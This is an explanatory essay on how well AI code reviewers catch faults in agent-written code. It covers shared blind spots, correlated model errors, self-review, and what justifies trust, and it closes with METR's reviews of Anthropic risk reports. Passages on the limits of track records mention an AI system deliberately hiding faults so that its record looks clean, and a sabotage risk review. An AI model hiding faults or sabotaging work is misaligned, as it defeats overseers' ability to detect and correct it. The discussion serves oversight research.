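These percentages measure how often authors acted on a comment, not how often the reviewer was right. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) recalled thinking a comment on her own code was wrong and needing an hour to discover it was right. A busier author might have dismissed it. Authors can also act on a good comment without fixing the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the problem are separate events, and that companies usually count only the first two.

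The reviewer's silence on the other 64% is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would miss some real faults in return for fewer false alarms. A comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

(chance it is right × harm prevented) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose the reviewer suspects a fault but gives it only a 5% chance of being real. The fault would waste 10 hours of work, checking takes half an hour, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another half hour through lost confidence. The expected benefit of reporting the fault is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.475 = −0.475 hours, so the reviewer should not report it. If the fault would waste 1,000 hours, the expected benefit is about 49 hours and the reviewer should report it. An overseer of critical software therefore needs a reviewer that reports more doubtful faults than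 most developers would tolerate. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions about what to report for each repository.

Trębacz and colleagues also tested what happens when the reviewer has less time to think. They took faults that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, and measured what share of them the new reviewer found on different thinking budgets. As the budget shrank, this share fell faster on agent-written code than on human-written code. Perhaps the agent had already removed the easy faults from its own code. Or the reviewer may have found the agent's mistakes harder to see because the two are the same underlying model, which Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge. The test can't distinguish these explanations, and it contains no faults that both people and the earlier reviewer had overlooked.

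Anthropic's reviewer sends several agents to look for bugs in parallel and then tries to filter out false alarms. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that after it introduced the reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments more than tripled, to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

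Anthropic also ran its reviewer on old code changes, and estimates that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That is a good result, since engineers had missed all of those bugs. But Anthropic doesn't report how serious the bugs in that third were or how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. It says its engineers wrote the faulty code, so the estimate may not apply to code that Claude wrote. The estimate also leaves out bugs that have not yet caused an incident.

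### How many faults AI reviewers find

Results vary widely across public tests. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), AI reviewers raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 584 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect, and the best reviewers found about a third of the defects.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports the most favourable results, from 1,800 review tasks. The best AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, could make five comments per change. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged, and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

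The 64.2% is encouraging for a company that keeps its human reviewers, because it suggests AI can catch many of the bugs they let through. A company that drops them should worry about the fifth of pre-merge bugs that people found and the AI missed. The AI's performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on code from two companies' private repositories. It was worse on large pull requests that mixed different kinds of change, the kind Salesforce's engineers said AI often produces.

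Many projects already leave the review of agents' work to AI or to nobody. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, although a maintainer may have looked without commenting. AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the rest.

According to *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45% of the agents' pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The paper attributes the difference to unhelpful AI review comments. But it may be that people reviewed the changes they already wanted, and that the others would have been abandoned regardless of the AI's comments.

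### A worked example of shared blind spots

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection, but concedes that a model may miss the same kinds of fault when reviewing code as when writing it. This can greatly affect an overseer.

Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer misses 30% of serious faults. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty and the reviewer misses 30 of them, or 3% of all changes. Now suppose half of the faults are of a kind that both the agent and the reviewer overlook, such as failing to handle a customer closing an account while a payment is on its way. The reviewer misses all 50 of these and 30% of the other 50, for a total of 65 faulty changes, or 6.5% of all changes.

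Adding a second reviewer makes the difference starker. Under the table's assumptions, the second reviewer also misses 30% of the faults outside the shared blind spot, and its misses there are unrelated to the first reviewer's.

| Faulty changes that slip through, per 1,000 | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No shared blind spot | 30 | 9 |
| Half the faults in a shared blind spot | 65 | about 55 |

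The second reviewer removes 21 of the 30 remaining faults if there is no shared blind spot, but only about 10 of 65 if there is one. In the second case, no number of similar reviewers could bring the number of remaining faults below 50. A company could easily overlook this if it tested the reviewer on faults in code by other authors, because it would measure a miss rate of 30% when the rate for its own agent's faults was 65%.

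### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of one half in that example is invented, but researchers have measured how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

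Shared errors can make a vote worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters.

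Questions about law and the future may be a poor guide to code. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides closer evidence by repeating an experiment from 1986. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, which decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the task to coding agents built on models from several companies, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. The researchers then ran all 48 on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

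Much of the overlap came from one piece of geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) also contains them. If the limit is 2.2, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages, and a reviewer that also started with the larger circle could easily approve the faulty code.

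Running three programs and taking the majority answer still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program made, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 programming problems to measure how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs' failures are related. Voting among five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that unrelated failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when the same model had written all five.

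### Whether a reviewer sees its own mistakes

A model that makes a mistake while writing may still detect it while reading, as people often do. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested this by having eleven models convert short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. The test relied on operations that changed meaning between the two versions. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3.

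On the functions with such traps, the models changed the results in 262 attempts. The researchers then showed each model the old and new code, without telling it that it had written the new code, and asked whether the behaviour was the same. In 83 cases (32%) the model wrongly answered yes. About half of the models never endorsed a faulty conversion of their own, while one endorsed all of its own. In one answer, that model correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions, then concluded that the results would stay the same. Its explanation might have reassured a reader, but running the function once on 5 and 2 would have exposed the fault.

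*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared self-review with review by another company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each then reviewed both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected version as final.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
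|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own faulty programs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it reviews its code. Claude fixed somewhat more of GPT-5.5's faulty programs. But when Claude was the writer, a different reviewer was no better than Claude at finding faults and broke 13 programs that had worked. An independent reviewer can therefore do harm if it is less able than the writer and is allowed to change the code. Requiring the reviewer to produce a failing test before changing anything would probably have saved most of those programs.

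It is also hard to tell whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs and documents containing 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Because the errors were planted, they also weren't necessarily ones that the writing model was prone to make.

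### How well agents understand code

AI reviewers may also miss faults because they don't understand the program well enough. In *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (October 2026), Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested how well coding agents understand programs. They generated 6,840 programming tasks, such as deleting every function that nothing calls or passing a new value down a chain of functions. Language models without tools did worse as the programs grew. Six agents with tools stayed close to perfect on most of the tasks, often by writing small scripts that searched or edited the code for them.

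A script can find every use of a function without anyone, human or machine, knowing what the function is for. So the researchers designed a task that was harder to hand over to a script. The agent received two classes (self-contained bundles of code) that did almost the same calculations in differently written lines. It had to move everything they had in common into a third class and keep the differences. The first two lines below do the same thing, and the third does not:

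```python
total = 3 * a + b
x = b + a + a + a
x = b + a + a - a
```

The agents' accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200, and it also fell when there were more differences to find. Restoring the original variable names helped the agents more than removing any other disguise the researchers had used. This suggests that the agents rely heavily on names, as Wentworth said of people who read causal diagrams.

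In over 90% of the agents' mistakes in this task, the program still behaved correctly and the agent had only failed to recognise that some lines were equivalent. Such mistakes matter little when an agent is tidying code, but more in a review, where the job is often to establish whether a rewritten function still does what the old one did. The tasks were artificial, but Balepur and colleagues found a hint of the same weakness in real bug repairs. The number of steps an agent spent reading and analysing code predicted failure slightly better than the number of lines it edited, though neither predicted it well.

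Reviewers could compensate by running the code, since two functions that give different results on the same input can't be equivalent. But reviewers rarely run code. In the benchmark with 1,800 review tasks, Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the others reading and searching.

### What would justify trust in a coding agent

A coding agent's track record is most useful when it covers one version of the system doing one kind of work. For example, Meta keeps a separate record for each of RACER's runbooks. An agent's record of deleting unused code is good evidence of how well it will handle the next deletion, but almost no evidence of how well it will build a new payment system.

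Who judges the system's success also matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done the task without needing correction. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. The improvement is probably real because it is so large, but the 76% figure is less certain.

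A track record contains only the faults that somebody noticed. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, and engineers find nine faults in the 900 they can check properly. The other 100 involve heavily optimised code that they can't really judge, and they find no faults there. The record shows nine faults in 1,000 tasks, but the fault rate on the hard tasks could be 1% or 30%. There is some reason to fear the higher figure, because developers can correct and retrain a model only where they can see that it went wrong.

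A company could measure part of this gap by having junior engineers supervise an agent on work that is too hard for them to check, then having specialists examine the same work. If the juniors found two faults in 100 changes and the specialists found twelve, the company would know roughly how many faults the juniors had missed. It still wouldn't know how the agent behaves on work that is too hard for the specialists. A good record is even weaker evidence against deliberate faults, because a system that hid them well would have the same record as one that introduced none.

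A model has no job or reputation to lose, so nobody can hold it accountable as they would a colleague. When Anthropic launched its AI code reviewer, it left approval of changes to people. But Trębacz said OpenAI was already seeing developers rely on AI review as proof that code was safe.

Good records make it easier to hold someone responsible for a failure and to repair the damage. A company can log which model version wrote each change, which version reviewed it and who approved it. If engineers then discover that both models mishandle closed accounts, they can search every change that the same two models wrote and reviewed for similar errors.

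### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outsiders can check a developer's case for trusting its system. In 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. That claim is much broader than a claim that a program is correct, and nobody could settle it by reading code.

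METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't establish it. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

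A reviewer who looked only at the conclusion would have passed the report. METR examined the argument separately and showed that the same reasoning could have supported a false conclusion about a more capable model. METR was less critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on whether Opus 4.6 might work against its developers or users. There, METR judged that the evidence was generally presented clearly, though it suggested further analysis in places.

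Such reviews can go out of date before they appear. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* states that its findings don't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic's researchers were already using that model in March 2026, and METR was still reviewing the report about its predecessor in late April. A company that replaces its coding model every few months would have the same trouble with any evaluation that takes a few months.

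METR also depended on Anthropic for unpublished material and, in these two cases, for the argument it was judging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a more independent pilot, in which METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That approach still requires companies to take part. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that when Anthropic published its next risk report in August, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review but had not done so. An overseer at a company that only uses Claude has no such authority and can do little more than test the model on the company's own work.
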